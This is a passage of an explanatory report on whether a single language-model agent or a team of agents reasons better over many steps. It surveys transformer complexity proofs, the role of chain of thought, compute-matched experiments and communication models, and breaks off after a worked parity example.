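# Single-agent language models and modular systems: which reasons better over many steps, and why

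## The claim and the terms it uses

A large language model is a computer program that writes text one small piece at a time, choosing each piece based on the text before it. It is called an agent when it works in a loop, taking an action such as a web search, reading the result and deciding what to do next. Developers can give a long problem to one agent, which works through every step itself. They can also build a modular system, which divides the reasoning among several agents that message one another, or among agents and ordinary programs that check or calculate. Researchers disagree about which arrangement reasons better over many steps. Many argue that one agent cannot match a modular system, others argue the opposite, and the two groups often measure different things.

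### The case for dividing the work

*Advanced Assistance for Traffic Crash Analysis* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) states the claim unusually plainly, saying that single-agent systems "remain fundamentally constrained". The paper uses this claim to justify a two-agent system built to work out what happened just before 277 rear-end collisions. One model writes a reconstruction from the crash record and a diagram of the scene. The other compares that reconstruction with data from the cars' event recorders and identifies which recording belongs to the first impact. The paper argues that a single agent is limited to its underlying model's knowledge, has difficulty handling text, images and sensor data together, and rarely reaches expert level in several fields at once. It also argues that a single agent usually has no way to catch its own early mistakes, which then spoil the later steps.

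Xu and colleagues' system got all 4,155 trials right, but they did not run a single agent on the same cases. They compared the system with two research analysts, who reached 92.31 per cent on the 39 hardest cases. When they removed a set of reasoning rules from the second model's instructions, accuracy on those cases fell from 99.7 to 96.5 per cent. This drop is decent evidence that careful instructions help, but neither comparison tests how many agents the job needs. They split the work for a practical reason, which was that only Claude 3.7, of the models they screened, read the scene diagrams consistently, and they wanted specialised reasoning models for the rest.

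Wheeler and Jeunen (2025), in *Procedural Memory Is Not All You Need*, make a broader argument from psychology. They compare a language model's skill to procedural memory, the kind that lets a pianist play a practised piece. They point out that the model keeps nothing from earlier sessions unless someone puts it back into the prompt, that the prompt has a maximum length, and that no mechanism turns experience into lasting knowledge. They propose using one module for structured knowledge, another for linking actions with outcomes, and a language model to put the results into words. They concede that connecting modules creates its own problems, including errors that spread from one module to another. Much of their argument concerns memory between sessions (their example is a customer-service bot that forgets a customer's earlier messages), so it applies only partly to a long chain of reasoning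 within one session.

Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, gives builders a longer list of reasons to use several agents. Specialised agents can have their own instructions and tools. Independent subtasks can run at the same time. A second agent can check the first, and a group may show abilities that no member has alone. A complex job can also require more text than one agent can hold. Roitman treats the choice between one agent and several as settled, and the organisation of the team as the remaining question. But the guide advises starting with a simple design and adding agents only after measuring its limits. It also notes that a manager agent coordinating the others must hold the state of the whole task, so it can run out of space too.

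The literature repeatedly cites limited context, lack of specialisation, no error checking and no parallel work as weaknesses of single agents. *CAI Fluency* (2025), a framework for using AI in cybersecurity, gives nearly the same list. *Graph Engineering in the Era of LLM Agents* (2026) adds that a single loop forces the branches of a task into one sequence, which wastes time and makes failures hard to locate. Some researchers now treat the claim as a premise. *Scaling LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), for example, uses one agent as its baseline because a well-designed team "is expected to outperform single-agent systems".

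Of these reasons, error checking needs the most care. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that copies of one model with different role names do not automatically supply independent evidence. A critic that receives the same misleading text as the agent it reviews is not an external check, but one with a different model, a test it can run or a separate source of facts is closer to being one.

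### One question, two designs

Language models read and write tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Nearly all current models are transformers, neural networks that use a mechanism called attention to draw on earlier tokens when processing each token. A transformer produces each new token in one forward pass, which is a single run through its fixed number of layers. The model then adds the token to its context, which is all the text it can read when producing the next token, and begins another forward pass. The context window is the maximum length of the context.

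A language model can read back its own output, so it can work in stages. A chain of thought is a series of intermediate steps that a model writes out before it answers. *A Survey of Frontiers in LLM Reasoning* (Ke, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) dates the surge of research on machine reasoning to the introduction of this technique in 2022, when an instruction as simple as "Let us think step by step" raised accuracy substantially. Newer models learn in training to write out these steps.

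Answering a multi-hop question requires finding several facts and linking them in order. An example is "Who was king of the country where the author of *The Little Mermaid* was born, in the year of his birth?" A single agent writes that the author is Hans Christian Andersen, then that he was born in Denmark in 1805, then that Christian VII was king of Denmark that year. When it writes the last step, the question and both earlier steps are still in its context.

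A team might follow the sequential design that *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) uses as its main comparison. A planner reads the question and writes an ordered list of subtasks: name the author, find the place and year of birth, find the king. The first worker supplies Andersen's name, the second uses it to find the country and year, and the third uses those to find the king. An aggregator reads the workers' results and writes the answer. A handoff is a point where one agent passes a message or summary to another, which continues from it.

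If the second worker reports "Denmark" but leaves out 1805, and the third worker sees only that message, the third worker has to guess the year or find it again. A single agent cannot lose the date in this way, because the date stays in its context. But the third worker has only a line or two to read, whereas a single agent fifty steps into a longer problem must find the date among thousands of tokens of older notes. Much of the dispute is about which of these problems is worse.

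The two designs also divide their reasoning differently. Tran and Kiela give each system a thinking-token budget, the total number of tokens it may use for intermediate reasoning, excluding prompts and final answers. With a budget of 3,000 tokens, the single agent can use all 3,000 on one chain, while three workers get 1,000 each. The team saves no time here because each worker must wait for the previous one to finish.

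### Three versions of the claim

"One agent cannot match a team" can mean at least three things, and papers slide between them.

The strongest version of the claim is that a single model cannot compute the answer at all. Establishing this takes an argument about the machine, such as a proof that no transformer of a given size can solve a class of problems within a given number of steps. Poor test scores are not enough, because a better prompt or a better-trained model may still succeed. If any method lets a single model solve a problem reliably, the claim is false for that problem. Wheeler and Jeunen come close to this version when they write that embeddings, the numerical vectors in which a model encodes language, cannot support an inference such as "all mammals breathe air, whales are mammals, so whales breathe air". They argue from how models store knowledge and do not give a proof. The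 claim is trivially true in one case, since a model cannot fit a document longer than its context window into one context.

A weaker version of the claim is that a single agent can get the right answer but does so less often than a team. Testing this requires a comparison over many questions, with margins of error, and the result applies only to the tasks and models tested. A team could, for example, be more accurate on financial research but less accurate on planning.

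The third version is that a single agent reaches the same accuracy but needs more time or money. To test it, researchers have to measure tokens, money spent and elapsed time at a fixed level of accuracy. Ten agents searching at once may finish sooner than one but cost more. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, found that its agents use about four times as many tokens as a chat and its multi-agent systems about fifteen times as many, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Deploys Multiple Claude Agents for 'Research' Tool*. By those figures, a multi-agent system uses nearly four times as many tokens as a single agent, though the two were probably doing different jobs.

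A single example can seem to support all three versions of the claim. Anthropic's *How we built our multi agent research system* describes a request for all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500 share index. A team of agents split up the search and found the answers, while a single agent searched slowly, in sequence, and failed. The example supports a claim about time, or about how often an agent gives up, better than a claim of impossibility, because nothing in the task prevents a single agent from working through the companies one by one and keeping a list.

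### What a fair test holds equal

To test whether dividing the labour helps, an experimenter has to change only that. The single agent and the team need the same model, information and tools. If the team can search the web and the single agent cannot, the experiment measures the value of web search. Instructions matter too, as the crash study showed. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) criticise earlier evaluations for comparing designs with different prompts, tools and computing budgets. They held all of these constant across 260 configurations.

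Compute, the amount of calculation a system performs, is the condition that researchers most often neglect. Nearly any method improves with more of it. A single agent can use extra compute to reason for longer, or to answer the question several times and take the most common answer (self-consistency). If a team outperforms a single agent but uses several times as many tokens, the extra tokens may explain the difference.

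On Anthropic's internal research test, a team led by Claude Opus 4, with the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 as subagents, outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2 per cent. Anthropic also found that token use alone explained 80 per cent of the variation in scores on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web. It concluded that multi-agent systems work "mainly because they help spend enough tokens". The 90.2 per cent figure is useful to a customer deciding what to buy, but it doesn't show how well a single agent would have done with the same number of tokens. Tran and Kiela found that on multi-hop questions, single agents generally match or beat teams when both have the same thinking budget.

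If a single agent cannot use extra tokens because its context is full or it stops early, a team that can use them has a real advantage. Tran and Kiela observed that the visible reasoning of a single Gemini 2.5 agent tended to level off well below the requested token budget. A good experiment therefore reports both how many tokens each system used and how many it was allowed, and preferably tests several budgets.

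"Equal compute" also depends on the unit, so two experimenters who both claim to have equalised it may mean quite different things. Counting only thinking tokens leaves out everything an agent reads. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *DigDig* (2026) reports that reading accounts for the high cost of coding agents, which reread all the accumulated text before every action. An imaginary ledger in Anchan and Sen's *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) shows the effect. The instructions take 1,000 tokens and each transaction adds 400. An agent that handles 100 transactions in one context has 41,000 tokens in that context at the last step and reads about 2.1 million over the whole job. If a fresh agent takes over after every five transactions, starting from the instructions and a 300-token summary, the total is about 250,000, though the thinking budgets could be identical. Caching, which lets a system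 reuse its processing of earlier text, would shrink the difference in money.

### Where one agent ends

In practice the line between one agent and several is hard to draw. Willison (2025), a programmer who was sceptical of multi-agent systems until Anthropic's account changed his mind, had already noticed that the company's coding tool, Claude Code, hands some research tasks to a "sub-agent" through a tool call, much as it would run a web search. *Claude Code Swarms* (Osmani, 2026) describes how, by February 2026, a lead agent in Claude Code could delegate to several teammates working in parallel. *Subagents vs Agent Skills* (2026) treats subagents chiefly as a way of opening fresh context windows. This shortens the longest context that any one window must process, but some information has to be repeated across windows.

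A team of agents can also be converted into a single agent. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) describes how to do this by giving one agent a library of skills, or reusable capabilities, that it selects as needed. The converted agent came close to the team's performance with far fewer tokens and less delay, but its choices became unreliable once the library held too many similar skills. An agent can also create a handoff without a second agent by clearing its own context and continuing from a summary.

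Kim and colleagues define a single-agent system by its "solitary reasoning locus", meaning that one model instance controls a single sequential loop, even if it uses tools, reviews its own work or writes a chain of thought. This report uses a slightly stricter definition, which separates the mechanisms better. A single-agent system is one model instance that does all the reasoning in one continuous context, with or without tools. A multi-agent system has two or more model instances with separate contexts that exchange messages. A modular system is any system that divides reasoning among parts, whether those parts are agents, checkers, solvers or other programs.

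Under these definitions, a model that calls a copy of itself with a fresh context is a multi-agent system, whatever its maker calls it. A model that clears its context and continues from its own notes falls between the categories. It has only one agent, but it uses decomposition, which means splitting a task into subtasks for separate contexts, and it runs the same risk of losing information at each split. A model that runs a search or a short calculation is still a single agent with tools. If it passes a logic puzzle to a solver that does the deduction, the system is also modular. Its success is then evidence for using a solver, but doesn't show whether a second language model would help.

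## What one transformer can compute, with and without written steps

The strongest version of the claim, that a single model cannot compute the answer at all, rests on mathematical proofs about transformers. Most of these proofs concern a network that must answer in one forward pass, right after reading the question. They are sound, and some need no unproved assumptions. But an agent that writes out intermediate steps runs many forward passes, and for such an agent, other proofs in the same literature support the opposite conclusion.

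### Two look-ups in one layer

Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024), in *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture*, proved a limit on transformers' ability to compose functions, which means feeding the output of one function into another. A function here is a table that gives one output for each input. One of their examples is about as simple as a multi-hop question can be. The prompt lists people's mothers (John's mother is Helen) and professions (Helen is a doctor), then asks for the profession of John's mother. If g is the table of mothers, f is the table of professions and x is John, the model has to find g(x), which is Helen, and then f(g(x)), which is doctor.

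The proof covers one attention layer, the part of a transformer that moves information between tokens. The layer has H attention heads that work in parallel. At each position, a head compares the token there with the other tokens in the context, weights each one by how well it matches, and outputs a weighted average of their contents as a list of d numbers, each with p bits of precision. The proof allows any rule for combining the heads' outputs.

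Peng and colleagues model a transformer layer as a communication problem among three people. Faye knows f, Grace knows g, and Xavier has to compute f(g(x)). All three can know x. Faye and Grace may each send Xavier a message, but they may not talk to each other.

Grace only has to send g(x), the name Helen. Faye doesn't know that Helen is the person who matters, so her message has to let Xavier look up anyone. If each table has n entries and n possible outputs, Faye might hold any of n^n tables, and she needs n log n bits to identify hers (the logarithm is base two). If she sends fewer, at least two tables would produce the same message. Those tables disagree about at least one person, and if that person is John's mother, Xavier can't know which profession is right.

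These three people could also compute an attention layer together. Each head takes a weighted average, which is one sum divided by another, so Faye can add up the contributions from the tokens that describe f, Grace can do the same for g, and Xavier can combine the parts and divide. For each of the H heads, Faye sends d numbers for the numerator and one for the denominator, at p bits each, for a total of H(d+1)p bits. If the layer always gave the right answer, Xavier could always get it from a message of that length. So when H(d+1)p is smaller than n log n, the layer must get some questions wrong.

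In a layer with 32 heads, 128 numbers per head and 16 bits per number, Faye's message has 32 × 129 × 16 = 66,048 bits. The d in the formula is the output size of a single head, not the width of the whole model. Since n log n first exceeds 66,048 at n = 5,335, the theorem applies to tables of about 5,340 entries or more. Two tables of that size make nearly 10,700 short sentences, which would fit in a large modern context window.

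Just above that size, though, the theorem guarantees hardly any errors. The guaranteed error rate, averaged over random tables and questions, is R/(3n log n), where R is the number of bits by which Faye's message falls short. With 10,000 entries the rate is about 17 per cent, and it stays below a third however large the tables grow.

The proof hardly depends on the table of mothers. Peng and colleagues point out that the same reasoning applies to a prompt that lists famous people's birthplaces and ends by asking where Einstein was born, as long as the answer has to appear at the last token. In a single layer, attention at a position can search only for what that position already represents. Attention at the token for John can find John's mother, but it can't search for Helen in the same layer, because that position doesn't represent Helen until the layer has finished.

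A second layer lets a transformer do a second search. *InfoFlow* (2026) proves that one-layer and two-layer transformers differ in this way, and constructs a small two-layer network, with one head per layer, that computes the function used in the proof. *Lower bounds on transformers with infinite precision* (2024) proves that a one-layer transformer of limited size fails at function composition even when its numbers have unlimited precision.

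Large language models have dozens of layers, so these one-layer results don't apply to them directly. Peng and colleagues suspected that deeper models share the weakness and collected some wrong answers from real models as anecdotal evidence. They acknowledge, however, that their proof does not extend to more than one layer. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) gives the same warning about later one-layer theorems on composition and three-way matching, and treats the effect of extra layers on those tasks as a question for experiments.

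### More layers, longer chains

Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, proved the first limit on models with any fixed number of layers that does not rest on an unproved assumption. Their proof uses a feature of nearly all current language models, which is that a token can attend to earlier tokens but not to later ones. (Researchers call such models decoder-only.)

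Chen and colleagues define an autoregressive communication model and prove that its players can reproduce anything an L-layer decoder-only transformer computes. They divide the prompt into blocks and give each block to a player. The players communicate in L rounds, one for each layer. In each round, every player sends what it knows to all players with earlier blocks, and each of them replies with at most 2Hdp bits per token in the sender's block. The sender keeps the replies, but the players who replied forget what it sent, because no information flows from later tokens to earlier ones in a decoder-only model. After L rounds, the player with the last block must give the answer.

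The task is a chain of L functions, most of which take both the previous result and a new piece of the question as input. An everyday version would be to find Maria's employer, then the city where that employer had its head office in 1990, then the mayor of that city in the year the question names. The prompt lists the functions' tables in reverse order of use, followed by the question, so the network has no access to the city or the year when it processes the table of mayors. It therefore cannot pick out the relevant entry, and the table is too big to pass on whole.

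After each round, Chen and colleagues find a large collection of possible tables that would all have produced the same messages. Their proof shows that enough of these tables remain after the last round for two of them to require different answers. The last player has received the same messages in both cases, so its answer must be wrong in one of them.

According to the theorem, an L-layer model fails whenever Hdp is at most n^(1/2^(4L)), where n is now the length of the prompt. The bound is very weak in practice. With 32 heads, 128 numbers per head and 16 bits per number, Hdp is 65,536, or 2^16. For a single layer the exponent is 1/16, so the theorem applies only to prompts of at least 2^256 tokens, a number with 78 digits. For two layers, the minimum is 2^4096 tokens. The result matters because it shows that every fixed depth has some limit, but it does not identify a task that a deployed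 model would fail.

Chen and colleagues also prove that a network with L+1 layers can solve the L-step task while remaining small, whereas a network with L layers has to grow with a power of the prompt length. If tokens could attend in both directions, about log L layers would be enough, so much of the difficulty comes from the order in which the model reads the prompt.

Chains without those extra inputs are easier still. In *Limit Analysis for Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Tasks*, Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied prompts made of links such as 1→2, 2→3 and 3→4, where the model has to start from one number and follow the links. Attention works at every position at once, so one layer can join many pairs of neighbouring links, and the next can join the resulting pieces. The number of steps the model can follow therefore at least doubles with each layer. Tian and colleagues calculate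 that a model with L layers can follow a maximum of between 2^(L−1) − 1 and (3^(L−1) − 1)/2 steps in one pass, which is three or four steps for three layers and between 31 and 121 for six.

These figures depend on the rules Tian and colleagues assumed for how information spreads, and on a network wide enough to hold all the partial chains. They don't contradict Chen and colleagues' theorem. In the task with the employer and the mayor, the network can't join two tables ahead of time because that requires the year from the question, which comes later in the prompt.

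### Circuits and unproved assumptions

Another approach treats the network as an electronic circuit. TC0 is the class of problems that circuits of fixed depth and reasonable size can solve using AND, OR, NOT and threshold gates. A threshold gate outputs 1 if a weighted sum of its inputs reaches a set value. Fixed depth means that the number of gates a signal passes through on its way to the output doesn't grow with the length of the input, though the total number of gates may.

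A transformer has a similar shape, with a fixed number of layers that each do many additions and comparisons in parallel. As Peng and colleagues recount, William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2023) that everything a transformer can compute in one forward pass is in TC0, provided its numerical precision grows no faster than the logarithm of the input length.

This result limits transformers only if some problem of interest lies outside TC0. The usual candidate is state tracking, or working out the final state after a sequence of changes. An example is finding where the first of five cups in a row ends up after a long series of moves, each of which rotates three of the cups. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) uses the mathematical form of this puzzle as its example. The puzzle is at least as hard as any problem in NC1, the class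 of problems solvable by circuits of two-input gates whose depth grows with the logarithm of the input's length. If NC1 is larger than TC0, no transformer of fixed depth can track the cups through sequences of every length in one pass. Deeper networks could handle longer sequences, but we can't estimate how much longer from this argument.

Most complexity theorists expect NC1 to be larger than TC0, but nobody has proved it, and the known limits on threshold circuits are far too weak to prove it. According to Chen and colleagues, the strongest of these limits rule out only circuits with slightly more wires than inputs, while simulating a single attention layer takes at least n² wires for an input of length n. Their own theorem therefore had to use the one-way flow of information in decoder-only models.

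Peng and colleagues reach related conclusions by looking at memory. To compute one layer's output at one position, a program can loop through the tokens while keeping a few counters and a running total. A counter for a million-token prompt takes 20 bits. For the second layer, the program recalculates first-layer values as it needs them instead of storing them all. This is slow, but one forward pass then needs working memory that grows only with the logarithm of the prompt length. The class of problems that ordinary computers can solve within that much memory is called L.

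Several problems that resemble everyday reasoning probably lie outside L, though this depends on how L compares with three other classes. NL allows the same small memory as L but adds guessing, and the answer is yes if any sequence of guesses succeeds. Mod 2L also allows guessing, but the answer depends on whether the number of successful sequences is odd or even. P allows the number of steps to grow as any fixed power of the input length.

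| Problem | What it asks | One forward pass cannot solve all large cases unless |
|---|---|---|
| Derivability | Can a series of legal steps lead from a start to a goal? | L = NL |
| 2-SAT | Can a list of conditions of the form "A or B" all hold at once? | L = NL |
| Horn SAT | Are some facts and rules of the form "if A and B, then C" consistent? | L = P |
| Circuit evaluation | What is the output of a given circuit or nested calculation? | L = P |
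| Mod 2 SAT | Does a set of equations in odd-and-even arithmetic have a solution? | L = Mod 2L |

These conclusions apply to very large inputs, and the theory doesn't specify how large. Peng and colleagues add that the argument applies only when the number of dependent steps exceeds roughly the logarithm of the prompt length, which is about 17 for a prompt of 100,000 tokens. They think the argument helps explain why transformers do worse on multi-digit multiplication and logic puzzles as the number of steps rises. That is plausible, but models often fail on problems much smaller than those on which a theorem guarantees failure.

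These assumptions appear to be still open, although AI systems have settled many open problems in mathematics during 2026. In October OpenAI released a proof that random choices add nothing to what a computer can do with logarithmic memory, a result the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow lists in *Open No More* (2026). The proof does not cover the lucky guesses that define NL, so it does not settle whether L equals NL. In November Anthropic released a computer-checked proof that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP question. In *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), Fortnow calls it the most important complexity result of the year so far, but he explains that its method does not apply to the traditional classes, which include TC0 and NC1.

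Wide acceptance is weaker support than it used to be. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Fortnow, 2026) describes how OpenAI disproved a hypothesis about the difficulty of logical satisfiability problems that researchers had relied on since 1999. If TC0 and NC1 turned out to be equal, the argument about the cups would fail. Transformers might still be unable to solve the puzzle in one pass, because TC0 is only an upper limit on what they can do in one pass.

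### What writing adds

All these limits apply to a fixed number of forward passes, but a chain of thought adds a pass for every token the model writes.

In the composition example, the model reads the two tables and the question about John's mother, then writes "Helen" before answering. This takes one search, which a single layer can do. The last token in the context now represents Helen, so attention at that position can search the table of professions for her and find that she is a doctor. In terms of the three people, Grace has told everyone the name before Faye sends her message, so Faye can send just the relevant entry instead of describing her entire table. With 5,335 entries, this takes only 13 bits.

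Peng and colleagues write that a short chain of thought can plausibly get round their result on composition. In their example, a model first writes that Turing was born in London and then that London is in England. Chen and colleagues prove that written steps help with their harder task. A one-layer transformer that writes L intermediate steps can solve the L-step problem while staying small, but an L-layer transformer that writes nothing cannot. Their theorem was the first to prove the value of written steps without relying on an unproved assumption.

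Chen and colleagues credit Merrill and Sabharwal, Feng and colleagues, and Li and colleagues, among others, with a much stronger general result, that a transformer with a chain of thought can simulate any polynomial-time algorithm. The running time of such an algorithm grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length. Polynomial-time algorithms can solve every problem in the table above, as well as sorting, finding the shortest route through a network, and most of the other calculations that people routinely give to computers.

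The number of written steps needed depends on the problem. Two linked look-ups need one intermediate result, and a chain of L functions needs about L. For the cups, the model can write the new arrangement after each move, so the chain grows in proportion to the number of moves. To evaluate a circuit, it can write the value of one gate at a time, which takes one step per gate. In general, a model can simulate an algorithm by recording each operation, and the chain is roughly as long as the algorithm's running time. A problem that needs exponential time would need an exponentially long chain, but a team of agents would have to do the same total work.

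The proofs about single passes therefore don't show that one agent can't compute the answer to a problem that an efficient algorithm can solve. Any advantage a team has on these problems must come from accuracy, speed, cost or memory. A team gets past the single-pass limits the same way a lone agent does, by writing out intermediate results. When one worker sends "Helen" to the next, the message serves the same purpose as a written step in a chain of thought, and one model could write all of the team's messages itself.

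### How short a chain can be

Written steps take time and tokens, but Peng and colleagues prove that a model sometimes can't skip most of them. Their second theorem concerns repeated composition, in which the model applies the same function again and again, as in finding John's mother, then her mother, and so on. They prove that a one-layer transformer needs a number of written steps that grows at least in proportion to the square root of n/(Hdp), where n is again the number of entries in the table.

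The proof uses a problem called pointer chasing. Alice and Bob each hold half of a table, and each entry in one half points to an entry in the other. They follow the chain of pointers by taking turns. Alice looks up an entry and tells Bob the result, then Bob looks that up and tells Alice. If they talk for too few rounds, they have to exchange large parts of their halves instead. Alice and Bob can imitate each step of a one-layer model's chain of thought by exchanging a limited number of bits, so a model that solved the problem in very few steps would give them a method that earlier theorems rule out.

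The numbers are again far from practice. The proof applies the function √(n/(Hdp))/100 times. With Hdp at 65,536, a table would need about 655 million entries for one application and about 66 billion for ten. A real model also has many layers, and Tian and colleagues' calculations suggest that such a model could follow several links between one written token and the next.

The theorem does establish that, in principle, a model needs far more tokens for a long chain of dependent steps than for a single composition. The paper's introduction presents this as a weakness of chain of thought, but a person following a family tree back fifty generations would also look up fifty names. The result supports only the version of the claim about time and money, and only if some other design can do the job with less. A team whose members wait for one another's results has to follow the same links in the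 same order.

### The context window as working memory

The proofs that a transformer with a chain of thought can simulate any efficient algorithm also assume that its context can grow as long as the computation requires. But a real model that keeps everything it writes has to stop when its context window is full, even if each remaining step is easy.

The window also limits how much information the model can carry from one step to the next. A transformer's next output depends only on its fixed weights, the text in its context and any randomness in choosing the token. Systems store intermediate calculations to save time, but they could recompute these from the text. Suppose a model has a window of a million tokens and a vocabulary of 100,000. Each token carries at most about 16.6 bits, so the full window holds at most about 16.6 million bits, or roughly two megabytes. Without outside storage,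 that model can't do a computation that needs more working memory than this.

Memory is the only area where the strongest version of the claim clearly holds for a single agent that can write out its reasoning. Ten agents with separate context windows have ten times as much memory as one. But this advantage comes from the extra storage, and a single agent that can save notes to a file has it too.

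Long before it reaches that limit, a model that keeps all its old work may fill the window with text it no longer needs. For example, a computation might take a million steps but require only 1,000 tokens of stored information at any moment. An ordinary chain of thought would write about a million tokens and keep them all. A model that can erase text could use far less of the window. It would start with a 1,000-token record of the current state, write out the next 1,000 steps, write a new record of the state, and then delete everything before that record except the original question.

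With this method the context never holds more than about 3,000 tokens beyond the question, but the model writes about two million tokens in total, twice as many as before. For any computation that a chain of thought can carry out step by step, the context has to grow only with the memory the computation needs, not with its running time, and the model writes twice as many tokens. The reduction in context is greatest for long searches, which may try millions of possibilities but need to store only the current one and the steps that led to it.

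Recursive calls save memory in a similar way. Suppose a calculation combines about a million numbers in nested pairs, 20 levels deep. The model can hand the left half to a fresh context and keep only the result, do the same with the right half, and then combine the two results. Each half is split in the same way. At most one result is waiting at each level at any moment, so apart from the original numbers, the system has to store only about 20 values instead of a million.

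Only the recursive version counts as a multi-agent system, but both methods save memory by discarding intermediate work that the model no longer needs. Both calculations assume that the model keeps exactly the right information, so either method could discard something needed later, as can happen in any handoff.

### What training makes a model learn

A proof that a transformer can compute something shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. The positive results on chain of thought therefore describe the best that a model could do. An impossibility proof shows that no weights work, so the limits on single passes apply to every model of the kind they describe, however it is trained.

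The limits apply to a simplified network. Michael Hahn proved in 2020 that a transformer with hard attention, in which a head attends only to the best match, cannot tell whether a sequence contains an odd or an even number of ones. Chen and colleagues point out that two layers of an ordinary transformer, which average over many tokens, can solve the same problem.

The theory of what training produces is much less developed. *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data* (2025) reviews the existing guarantees and finds that they cover only networks of one or two layers, and that almost none involve a task with dependent steps. The only exception it identifies is the same odd-or-even problem, which a trainer can break into stages but a shallow network can also represent directly.

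*Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* reports that models can learn to answer multi-hop questions without writing intermediate steps, but only with a great deal of training data. It also finds evidence that questions with more hops require more layers. So a network may have enough layers for a task and still fail because it was trained on too few examples. Such a failure does not show that transformers cannot do the task.

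Tian and colleagues had more success with a small case. They trained a three-layer transformer with a large hidden dimension on their number-linking task, and it reached four steps in one pass, the maximum their theory allows. This is encouraging, but the task was artificial and short, so the result doesn't show whether a large model trained on ordinary text will write the right intermediate steps in a long problem, or copy each of them correctly. In experiments on compositional tasks, which measure this directly, accuracy often falls as the number of steps grows.

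## What is gained when several transformers share the input

A single agent that writes out its steps can carry out any efficient algorithm that fits in its context, so the benefit of a team has to be something other than computing power. A team might handle a longer input or finish sooner. In *Benefits and Limitations of Communication in Multi-Agent Reasoning*, Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra and colleagues (2025) worked out how large these gains can be for three kinds of task, and how many messages the agents must exchange to get them.

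### A team as a graph

Their model splits an input of N tokens equally among w agents, all copies of one transformer. This describes systems that give each agent a different chunk of a long document or a different part of a database, but not debates or votes, in which every agent reads the same text.

At each time step, an agent can write a token for itses own context or send one to another agent or to all the others. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues represent this as a graph. Each point is one agent at one time step, and each arrow is a token that leads to the next point, in the same agent's context or another's. One agent acts as manager and gives the answer.

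The graph has three measures. Size is the number of points, which is the total number of steps all the agents take. Depth is the length of the longest path, and it represents elapsed time because each step on a path has to wait for the one before. Communication is the number of steps at which an agent sends something. A message longer than one token counts as several one-token messages, which doesn't change any of the results.

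The transformers in the model use hard attention, as in Hahn's proof. Hard-attention transformers can simulate ordinary transformers with fixed width and numerical precision, so any limits on what they can compute also apply to those ordinary transformers.

### One agent can replay the whole team

Conservation of size is the most important theorem for the dispute. By this theorem, any multi-agent protocol has an equivalent single-agent protocol of the same size, up to a constant factor.

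The proof directly constructs a single agent that writes a label for the first agent, then the token that agent would have produced, and does the same for each other agent in turn. After each label, its attention reads only the tokens that the named agent would have had in its context, and the rest of the network does the same calculation as before. To choose the next label, it looks back to find which agent comes next, skipping any that have finished. Because it writes one label for each token, the single agent writes about twice as many tokens as the team.

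A single agent with enough context can therefore compute anything that a team of this kind can. Each agent in the team needs a window large enough only for its own text, but the single agent needs room for everyone's. Suppose ten agents each read 50,000 tokens of input and write another 50,000. Each needs a window of 100,000 tokens. A single agent replaying their work needs 500,000 tokens for the input and about a million for the labelled steps, or about 1.5 million in all. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that a single agent with a window of only a million tokens can match this team.

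The theorem also does not count the computation needed to read earlier tokens. Size treats every written token as one step, whether the agent has 1,000 or 1,000,000 earlier tokens in its context. On ordinary hardware, attention compares each new token with all the earlier ones, so the single agent may do far more arithmetic than the team even though the two protocols have nearly the same size.

Finally, the proof shows only that suitable weights exist for the single agent, which is enough to refute a claim of impossibility. It does not show whether an existing model could play ten roles in one context without mixing them up, which is a question about accuracy.

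### When more agents save time

Since a team can't reduce the total work by more than a constant factor, it can mainly gain by finishing sooner. If the work takes N steps in total, w agents need at least N/w steps of elapsed time. How close they get to that minimum depends on the task.

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues also prove that the time a team saves can't keep growing unless its agents send more messages. If a fixed number of messages is enough for any input length and any number of agents, a single agent can already solve the task in a fixed number of steps. This is because a transformer processes all the positions of its input in parallel, so it can do every agent's small share of the work while it reads.

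The table gives their results for the three tasks, leaving out constant factors.

| Task | Total steps | Steps in the longest chain | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall: find one item in a list | w | constant | constant |
| State tracking: follow N changes | N | N/w + log w | w |
| Multi-hop question with k hops | up to wk | k | k |

In the recall task, the input is a list of pairs, such as names and telephone numbers, and the goal is to find one person's number. Each agent searches its own part of the list with a single attention look-up, and the one that finds the name sends the number to the manager. A single agent is just as fast if the list fits in its context, so the team's only gain is that it can handle a longer list, which adds almost no overhead.

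A team saves time on state tracking. The simplest case is parity, which is whether a string of bits contains an even or odd number of ones. Given the string 11100100, a single agent goes through it one bit at a time and writes the parity so far (0 for even, 1 for odd), which gives 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0. It reaches the answer, 0, after eight steps.

Four agents can hold two bits each: 11, 10, 01 and 00. Working in parallel, they get the parities 0, 1, 1 and 0 after two steps. The first agent then sends its 0 to the second, which combines it with its own 1 and gets 1. Meanwhile, the third sends its 1 to the fourth, which also gets 1. In the last round, the second agent sends its 1 to the fourth, which combines it with its own 1 and gets 0.

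The team takes two steps to process the bits and two rounds to combine the results, so it finishes in four steps instead of eight. If sending a result and combining it count as separate steps, the total is six. The team does slightly more work overall, because it needs three combinations on top of the eight steps the single agent takes.

This method is called a prefix sum, and it saves more steps as the input grows. A single agent needs 1,024 steps for 1,024 bits. For N bits and w agents, the number of steps is N/w + log w, so 32 agents need 32 + 5 = 37 steps, and they send 31 messages. Most of the reduction comes from the first few dozen agents, since using 1,024 agents lowers the time only to 11 steps and raises the number of messages to 1,023.

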